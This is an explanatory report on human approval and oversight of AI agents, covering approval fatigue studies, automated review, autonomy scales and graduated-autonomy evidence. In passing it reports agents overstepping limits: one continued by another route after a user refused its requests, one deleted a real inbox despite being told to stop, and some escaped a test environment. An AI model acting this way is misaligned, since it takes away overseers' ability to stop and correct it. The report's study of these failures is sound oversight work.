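Approval thresholds have the same gap as limits on single payments, since many small actions can pass under them. A company can respond by requiring a check whenever the running total of actions reaches a set number. To find that number, it divides the loss it would accept between checks by the most that one action could lose. If it would accept a loss of €3,000 and the agent can give refunds of up to €20, a person should check the refunds after every 150. As with a shared budget, the total has to cover all the company's agents.

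An approval threshold also needs the right baseline. Suppose an online shop lets its agent adjust prices but requires approval for any cut of more than 5%. The agent lowers the price of a chair by 1% every day. No single cut needs approval, yet the price halves in about ten weeks. If the shop compared each new price with the last one a person approved, the sixth cut would need approval.

Errors can also multiply, because later actions depend on earlier ones. In an example from IMDA, an agent invents a stock figure and later steps order too much or too little. A manager approving each order might not catch the mistake, since every order would match the false figure on her screen. It would be better to check the stock figure before anything else relies on it. An action that changes nothing outside the company, such as updating a number in a spreadsheet, may therefore need a person's approval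 if enough later actions depend on it.

Running totals work only for harm that someone can count. Suppose a caller asks an office's agent when the building closes, which company maintains the alarm and when the caretaker is on holiday. Each answer is harmless by itself, but together they would help a burglar. Counting messages would not reveal this, and a person who approved each answer separately could miss it too. A reviewer would have to see the whole conversation to catch it, or the office could forbid the agent to discuss the building's security.

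### Harm that appears late

An action that looks harmless when the agent takes it can become hard to undo later. IMDA's update notes that a change may be difficult to reverse if it creates further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An agent that enters the wrong price on a website can correct it in seconds, but some customers may already have placed orders that the shop has to honour.

An undo button protects a company only if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of receipts in March and the system keeps deleted files for 30 days. The accountant first looks for the receipts in January, when she prepares the tax return. By then they cannot be recovered, although the company had rated the deletion as reversible. Keeping deleted files for 18 months would solve this and cost less than having a person approve each deletion, but data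 protection law may require the company to erase some personal data sooner.

Approval is weaker protection against delayed harm, because the reviewer may see nothing wrong at the time. IMDA gives the example of an agent that writes flawed code, which attackers can later exploit. The code may pass every test, and a programmer may approve it. The company can restore the earlier version once it discovers the flaw, but it cannot retrieve any data attackers have already taken.

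A company can still identify some of these actions in advance by asking what each one would make possible later. Keeping backups for less time, giving an account new access or turning off an alert does almost no immediate harm. But each makes some later mistake or attack harder to detect or repair, so each should wait for a person. The agencies' rule on logs follows the same reasoning, because the loss of a log matters only once something else has gone wrong and investigators need to know what the agent did.

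## Whether human approval works

Requiring human approval for an agent's action prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses harmful requests. To do that, the reviewer must understand what the agent is about to do, have time to consider it, be free to refuse, and decide to refuse. Failures at each step compound, so a reviewer who understands 80% of the harmful requests, has time to consider 80% of those, and refuses 80% of the ones that remain stops only about half of all the harmful requests.

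A reviewer has to approve legitimate requests as well as block harmful ones. Refusing everything would prevent all harm but make the agent useless, so a fair test of human approval counts both harmful requests approved and legitimate requests refused.

Human approval also works only if the agent complies when a user refuses. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking but carried on, apparently by another route. This may have been harmless, since an agent that is refused access to a file of passwords can sometimes finish the job without it. But the programmer could not tell whether the agent was still complying with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach.

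### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which at least suggests that they had read those plans, though many of the rejections may have been a matter of taste.

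Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

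Approval fatigue would produce a decline like this, but it explains only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The testers had none of their own code to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing approval requests with automated review. But the sample was large, and the experiment recorded people's behaviour directly instead of relying on their own accounts.

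People's own accounts of what they do are more flattering. In the survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In the interviews, one practitioner complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver some work.

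The survey cannot show how often practitioners approve something harmful, because Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. It is more useful for explaining why attention lapses. Familiar requests and deadlines reduced attention, while 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Focusing on those requests is sensible as long as dangerous requests are easy to recognise.

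### Switching approval off

Many users avoid approval requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

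This may mean people learn to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. But those who reach 750 sessions were probably more comfortable with agents from the start, so the comparison doesn't show that experience changed anyone's habits. It also doesn't show whether the sessions without approval went well.

Users appear to skip approval often, according to later figures from Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system.

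Such logs record real work, so they are better evidence of behaviour than a survey, but they omit the circumstances. Skipping the checks carries little risk inside a well-isolated sandbox but a lot on a company's live servers. Employers can still learn from the logs that, if staff can switch approval off, a written rule requiring a person to approve every command is weak evidence of how many commands a person actually sees.

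### Approving what nobody asked for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether people outside the software industry would stop an agent that exceeded its task. Each of 113 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

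Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- Per-action approval: 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- Automated review: a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the 44 people in this group.
- Rules written in advance: 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

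Per-action approval blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and automated review blocked 53.9%. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked only about 40%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the agent asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

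Across the experiment's three groups, participants approved 371 of 791 overreaching actions, or 47%, and those who reviewed every action refused most of the overreaching ones. Salerno and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that people explicitly approved most overreaching actions, which is true of the group with its own rules but not of the three groups combined.

Some of the approvals were also reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which no task required but few travellers would mind. Without that call, the approval rate was 32% with per-action approval and 61% in the group with its own rules, so the call does not explain the difference. People also changed their minds. In 56 cases, the assistant asked to take a kind of action that the person had said before the simulated day it should never take, and people approved 24 of these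 requests.

The experiment does not show why people with their own rules approved more. They may have felt that a request had passed a check, but Yan did not ask for their reasons, and the three arrangements differed in several ways. Yan also added participants to that group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them. The participants were not risking real money or messages, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show how months of requests affect attention.

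Participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the least. An organisation that asks its staff whether they feel in control of an agent will therefore learn little about how much control they actually have.

### Why refusal rates range from 14% to 60%

In a third experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt, with a short description of the action, refused 45% of the malicious requests, a rate between Anthropic's and Yan's.

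| Study | What participants were doing | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Judging requests | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, per-action approval | Supervising an assistant | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the range of results. But the lowest rate comes from the study in which bad requests were rarest and reviewers had other work to do, which are the conditions closest to those in an ordinary office. So an employee who sees one harmful request a month will probably do worse than a volunteer who sees one every minute.

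None of the three tested a professional who reviews a few important requests for her employer, such as payments above a threshold. She might do much better, but that can't be assumed. The invented payment example assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of errors. If she caught only 13.6%, reviewing the large payments would have cut their expected losses from €2,000 a month to about €1,730, instead of to €400. A firm can measure its own reviewers' catch rate as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally planting a harmless request that a careful reviewer should refuse.

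### The dispute among US officials

Approval also takes staff time, which some American agencies say they no longer have. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who would not give an agent his own privileges, also told the October conference in Washington that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He wants agents to do the work and report afterwards, but only with narrow access, a well-protected network and continuous monitoring. He also called for regulation of AI.

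Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. "[The] human has always to be in the loop," he said, MeriTalk reported. His argument was partly about responsibility. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun and said the giver would still answer for the consequences. He wanted agencies to use approved models, keep sensitive data inside their networks and define their policies and workflows before going ahead.

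Ankur Saini of the Department of Transportation said at an earlier conference that without removing people from the loop, "your human will always be your limiting factor", FedScoop reported. He was referring to the 500,000 trucking and bus inspections a year, but he would hand over to AI only low-risk work and "benign" decisions, because the government has to be able to explain and justify what it decides. Melody Bell, an official at the Department of Energy, said at the same conference that her side would never remove humans from the process.

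Saini's argument depends on how often the agent asks for approval. If each approval takes 30 seconds, approving 500,000 inspections a year once each would take about 4,200 hours, or the work of two or three people. Ten approvals per inspection would take about 25 people. An agency could probably afford two or three people but not 25, so requiring human approval need not limit the work much if it applies only to the step that matters.

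Rojas's argument shows that approval takes a lot of staff time, but not that agents are safe without it. A department with too few staff to approve actions may also have too few to read agents' reports and respond to alarms. Kevin Walsh, who leads an IT and cyber security team at the Government Accountability Office, told the October conference that the government doesn't have enough oversight of AI or enough ability to understand it.

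Phogat's rule has a different weakness, which is that an official who approves 97% of requests without reading them is still in the loop, and she will take the blame for a mistake she had little chance of preventing. The speakers may also have meant different things by "in the loop". FedScoop defines it as a person controlling whether an AI tool starts or stops an action. That could include an inspector who lets an agent request documents by itself but can halt it, an arrangement that might satisfy Saini and Rojas, and possibly Phogat.

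### Fewer requests, better explained

Reviewers cannot recognise some bad requests from an ordinary approval prompt. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the reviewer would have to know what went into the file to spot the problem.

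Hossain and colleagues compared four approval displays, each with 20 participants. Participants approved 55.0% of malicious requests with the ordinary prompt and 43.3% when they also saw the exact details of the action. The share fell to 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. It was 24.2% with a display that drew on the same facts but stated the consequence, for example that an attachment contained raw invoice data.

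Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference from the log runs from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Better information also had drawbacks. The median decision took 33 seconds with the last display, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

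A reviewer who needs twice as long for each request can handle half as many, so an organisation that explains its requests better also has to send fewer. But sending fewer requests is not enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, people with automated review made 10 decisions instead of 18, but they refused no more of the overreaching actions than people who reviewed everything.

The clearest display also depends on software that records where each piece of data came from. In a separate test, that software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported the other six as unknown. A reviewer who trusts a confident but wrong explanation could do worse than one who is given none, though Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested this.

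### Rules set in advance

Fatigue does not weaken a rule that settles a question in advance, because nobody has to review a request. Most of the rules in Yan's experiment did not do this. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", perhaps because they did not know what would come up. "Never" would have stopped the assistant's overreach there without hindering its work, since all the private information it tried to read was beyond its task.

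The other categories were too broad for a simple answer. Someone who chose "never" for spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. Participants' "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and 11 necessary ones. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as letting an agent write freely to one familiar recipient but having it ask before writing to new ones. A company is better placed than a traveller to write such rules, because it can check last year's payments and emails to see which cases recur.

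Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands, so an agent that learned its rules from their approvals would have treated those commands as ones the testers wanted.

### Automated review

Anthropic's alternative to asking the user is auto mode, in which a model checks the agent's riskier actions. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to consult the user.

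Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that it would have allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This result may not apply to attentive people who see only the hard cases, but it suggests that adding an inattentive reviewer to a decent automated one adds almost no protection.

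Records of real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign sessions to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have involved different work.

In an earlier, harder test, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted. The reviewing model missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When it missed a case, the model had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by treating a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite its history. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

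Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode compares well with a typical user who clicks through approval prompts, and somebody who already does that should probably switch. That comparison does not give a bank evidence for removing a trained employee who reviews five payments a day.

Automated review can work without a model's judgement. Hossain and colleagues used their data-tracking software to check each action against the user's restrictions and block violations. In 120 attack runs with one agent, this cut the number with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. But when the software had only partial records of what the agent had done, blocking every uncertain action cut the completion rate to about 77%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and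 stating what evidence is missing.

### Watching the agent and stopping it

Rojas's proposal to let agents work and report back relies on someone noticing trouble and being able to intervene. At the October conference, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet said that the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch", MeriTalk reported. He also wanted the monitoring to run outside the agent. That is good advice, even though his company sells security products.

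Telling an agent to stop may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. A reliable stop control has to cut off the agent's access without depending on the model to follow instructions.

People also have to watch what an agent is doing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, but 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. One interviewee could not see what sub-agents were doing or which instructions they were following. Even an attentive owner may react too slowly because agents work so quickly.

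Monitoring is therefore best suited to actions that somebody can undo. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown in which to cancel such actions. A ten-second countdown might let someone at her desk stop a badly worded email, but it wouldn't help if the agent sent the email while she was asleep.

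## Giving agents more freedom in stages

A company that has an employee approve every payment its agent makes will probably want to drop some of those approvals once the agent has worked well for a while. Under graduated autonomy, the company gives the agent more freedom in stages as evidence of safe operation accumulates, and withdraws that freedom after failures. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this approach but does not say how much evidence each step needs.

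A scheme for giving agents more freedom in stages needs levels of freedom, a standard of evidence for moving up, a person who decides, and events that move the agent back down. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) specifies all four. An agent at first only watches people work, then drafts in isolation, then drafts work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Each skill has its own level, so an agent might match invoices to orders by itself but still need approval for its emails to suppliers.

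To earn more freedom, the agent must rarely need correction by people, and its correction rate must be lower than it was three review periods earlier. A person then has to authorise the promotion, and the system records this. The requirement for improvement seems badly drafted because, taken literally, it would prevent an agent that never needed correcting from ever moving up, as its rate could not fall.

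The system lowers a skill's level automatically when the correction rate gets too high or the agent meets too much unfamiliar material. This makes sense because a needless demotion wastes some staff time, while a mistaken promotion can cost a large payment. Other proposals use different triggers. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), an agent that repairs computer networks can be demoted if people repeatedly override it. In *Soei* (2026), a coding agent loses its level if a new model performs worse on replayed tests.

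A demotion also has to apply to actions that are already waiting. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading order that is queued when the agent's trading limit falls. His system numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects orders that carry an old number. Similarly, a company that demotes its invoice agent on Wednesday needs to stop the payments the agent scheduled for Friday. Shajari has tested his system only with a simulated broker. Weber and Taneja's trial measured the quality of an agent's answers, not whether promoted agents behaved safely.

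### Three scales and one invoice agent

Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and the car industry has used levels of driving automation for years. Three recent scales for agents show that the choice of what to measure matters a great deal.

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, who separate capability from permission, rank how much autonomy an organisation allows. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. The third scale has three levels of authority for AI agents in US federal agencies. The consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes it in a FedScoop opinion article, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. Levels in the same row of the table are not equivalent.

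| Level | Zheng and colleagues: allowed autonomy | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | FedScoop: authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does a single task when a person calls on it | Operator: plans and directs the work, with help on demand | Advisory: reads approved information and makes proposals |
| 2 | Gives advice, which people act on | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Bounded: takes reversible actions in a tightly restricted setting |
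| 3 | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo actions or other protection | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Consequential: can take actions with legal, financial, security or operational consequences |
| 4 | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step | Approver: deals only with obstacles and consequential actions | None |
| 5 | Runs operations under policies that people set in advance | Observer: can only watch the agent or switch it off | None |

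Suppose a company's agent compares each invoice with the order, pays matching invoices of up to €500 by itself and asks an employee about the rest. On Feng and colleagues' scale it is at level 4, because the employee acts as an approver. On the federal ladder it is at level 3, the highest, because its payments have financial consequences and are hard to reverse. Its level on Zheng and colleagues' scale is unclear. It is at level 3 if the €500 cap counts as enough protection for payments that nobody approves, and at level 4 if it does not.

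If the company started requiring approval for every payment, the agent would clearly be at level 3 on Zheng and colleagues' scale and would probably drop to level 2 on the ladder. It would stay at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, since the employee would still be an approver. If the company instead took away the agent's access to payments and had it sort invoices into folders overnight, nobody could intervene except by switching it off. The agent would do less harm than before, but it would be at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

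The scales disagree because they measure different things. Feng and colleagues measure autonomy and deliberately leave out what the agent's tools can do, the ladder mostly measures authority, and Zheng and colleagues combine the two. A supplier's claim to sell a "level 3 agent" therefore means little unless the buyer knows which scale the supplier is using.

The proposals also differ on who decides. Tsipursky wants contracting officers and agencies' chief information officers to approve increases in authority. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. At ExxonMobil, reviewers start at the highest level the agent's capability permits and lower it until the risk is acceptable. If even level 1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

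ExxonMobil's data engineering agent could have operated at level 4, but the company held it at level 3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The company kept a second system, which helps engineers who run oil and gas wells, at level 2 although it was capable of level 3. That system only gives advice, because nobody can undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues say that an agent can move up as confidence grows, but none of the three proposals specifies how many successful runs should justify a promotion.

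### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability ε on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of ε at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes a large number of runs, n, without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. So 300 runs without a failure only support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. An agent that failed on average once in every 100 runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure.

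A short record without failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents do with add-on skills, calculates that ten clean approvals are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. The agent's actual rate is probably lower. If we assume that every failure rate was equally likely at the start, the chance of a failure on the eleventh run is about 8.3%, which is still far too high for an agent that makes payments.

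An invoice agent that makes 1,000 payments a month would complete 300 in about nine days and 3,000 in three months. Even if its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would make at least one bad payment in about 63% of months. The company therefore has to decide both what failure rate it can accept per payment and how many failures it can accept in a month or a year.

Starting the count again after each failure would defeat its purpose. An agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually complete 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average, so the company would promote it within about two months. Keeping every run in the count is safer. With one failure on record, the company needs about 470 runs to support the same claim as 300 clean runs.

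The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which similar runs rarely are. If 300 invoices come from only 20 suppliers, and the agent's mistakes depend on each supplier's invoice layout, the record is closer to 20 trials than to 300. After 20 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

Human review can also hide an agent's mistakes. If an employee catches the agent's bad payments before they go out, the record of completed payments stays clean however poor the agent is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that such a record is evidence about the reviewer. A company can count the employee's corrections instead, but a low count may only mean that she has stopped checking, so Weber and Taneja also recommend testing her with planted errors. The company could also have the agent record its decision on each invoice while an employee decides without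 seeing it. This takes more staff time, but it shows what the agent would have done alone.

Some failures also take months to appear. Medical researchers use the same 3/n rule when a drug trial finds no case of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial checked for harm, how many patients it followed and for how long. A company that gives its agent more freedom after nine days has left suppliers little time to report missing payments.

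### When a model, tool or task changes

The bound applies only to the agent and conditions that produced the record. A new model may make different mistakes, even if it makes fewer on average. A new tool gives the agent new ways to fail, and a new task can expose weaknesses that the old one did not. If the invoice agent starts handling refunds, its 3,000 clean payments provide little evidence about whether it will refund the right customer.

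Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to the current situation. His example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If markets become turbulent, the test results are still accurate, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. The agent itself hasn't changed, so a company that reviews permissions only after software updates would miss the need for a review.

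Feng and colleagues would cancel an agent's certificate when its model, tools or environment changed in a way that affected its behaviour, though renewal could be quick after a minor update. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. After a model upgrade, they would test both the agent's accuracy and whether it still respects these boundaries. In one of their examples, an agent helps to discharge hospital patients. An upgrade might make it better at comparing lists of medicines but less likely to refer a conflict to a doctor.

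Collecting 3,000 new runs after every change could take so long that the supplier releases another model first. The company can shorten this by keeping old invoices with known right answers and running each new model on them before the model handles real money. These replays can cover thousands of cases in a day. They are weaker evidence about fraud, because fraudsters will change their methods and the old invoices will not include the new ones.

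### Why PegasusAI Studio has not moved to autopilot

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system whose developers have chosen not to give its agents the highest level of autonomy. PegasusAI Studio is a website, built by a team from four American universities, where scientists use AI agents to write and run large computations on shared computers. The agent works under the scientist's own account, so it has no more privileges than the scientist, and the computer centre can trace every job to that person.

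The system has three levels. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the scientist makes herself. At "approve", it can make changes and run commands, but it needs her confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

The default is "approve". The agent can read logs and edit files in the scientist's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in her home directory, because a change there could alter the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if she has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

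In one case, a user was recreating the analysis behind the first image of a black hole. Two runs failed because three of the four software packages they needed had not been built properly. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval, fixed three more problems and resubmitted the work. The third run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two prompts.

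Thareja and colleagues say an agent might one day resubmit a failed run unattended after a repair. They have not allowed this because they want evidence that the agent can do it reliably without human correction. The system now records whether users asked the agent about a failed run, whether they ran the work again and how that ended. It then asks them whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. When the paper appeared, the researchers had no such feedback to evaluate, and most users were the system's developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

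The paper's four main case studies all ended in successful runs, but the researchers chose them. Even four random trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The planned records will not show how well repairs work without human approval, because a person will approve the resubmissions. A run can also finish without an error and still produce incorrect scientific results.

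The developers' restraint is slightly less strict than it sounds, since edits in project folders already go ahead without confirmation. It also causes little delay when the scientist is at her desk, but if a run fails at midnight, the repaired version has to wait until morning for her approval.

### Pressure to promote, and failures too rare to count

A company has a financial reason to give its agent more freedom early. It sees the savings in staff time every month, but it doesn't see the losses that a cautious decision prevented. Shajari notes that as software takes over whole services, autonomy becomes more valuable and misplaced authority more damaging. The added freedom can also be hard to withdraw. If the company dismisses the employees who used to check invoices, it has nobody to take the work back when the agent fails.

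One response is to set the standard before the trial begins, so that managers cannot lower it after seeing the savings. Arora and colleagues want teams to state in advance how much better than the existing process an agent must be. In their hospital example, it must reduce discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. Meeting that target can show that the agent is useful, but even if none of the 90 episodes involved serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3.3%. Testing for safety requires a separate and much longer trial.

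Another response is to give the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's promotion, such as the outside certifier that Feng and colleagues propose. In their proposal, the certifier could be a government body, a non-profit organisation or a company, though a company that depends on fees from agent developers would have a reason to be lenient. Certifiers would also need developers to share far more than many do now. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety tests.

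Tsipursky thinks that staged authority will speed up adoption, because leaders delegate more when they know an agent's limits and can stop it. He helps organisations adopt AI, so he has an interest in this being true, but the claim is plausible. For example, a cautious finance director who would refuse to let an agent pay all invoices may let it pay those of up to €500.

Rare, severe failures are harder to test for. At 1,000 payments a month, a company would need 25 years without a ruinous payment to show that its agent makes fewer than one in every 100,000. By then it would have replaced the model many times. Simulated emergencies can reveal some of these failures sooner, but only those that somebody thought to simulate.

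A clean record can justify more freedom only where failures are frequent enough to show up and small enough to survive. Elsewhere, the limits have to stay in place whatever the agent's record. Arora and colleagues' hospital agent, for example, is never allowed to sign a discharge order.

### Whether any agent should have full autonomy

Some researchers would remove the top level altogether. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) argue that giving up more control to an agent increases the risks to people. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. Such an agent could override human control and cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. They support semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

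Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by considering how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They drew on research, surveys, news reports and product marketing, but did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They also found that some benefits, such as an agent's helpfulness, grow with autonomy. They oppose the last step because they judge that it adds many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.

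Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a strong reason to keep people in decisions where one mistake could be catastrophic, but a much weaker reason to have someone check a €40 invoice. The people in 1980 also had other warning systems to consult, whereas a reviewer who sees only an agent's summary may have nothing to compare it with.

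Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error, or that very advanced AI would need it to help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even the most advanced systems. Feng and colleagues think full autonomy might be justified in a narrower set of cases, where the material is so complex that human involvement makes the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world. But they accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and they too would keep some human control, since even their highest level of autonomy includes an emergency off-switch.

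They also mean different things by full autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may no longer be true by Mitchell and colleagues' definition. Coding agents already write and run their own code, so they become fully autonomous if the constraints around them fail. This arguably happened in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. Nobody had decided to allow it, so a rule against granting full autonomy would not have stopped them, though better isolation might have.

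A company can accept Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion and still give its agents more freedom in stages, as long as it stops before the last stage. It may lose very little by stopping there. In the invented example of 1,000 payments a month, letting the agent make the 20 largest without approval would save an hour of an employee's time, worth €30, and leave €400,000 of payments unchecked.
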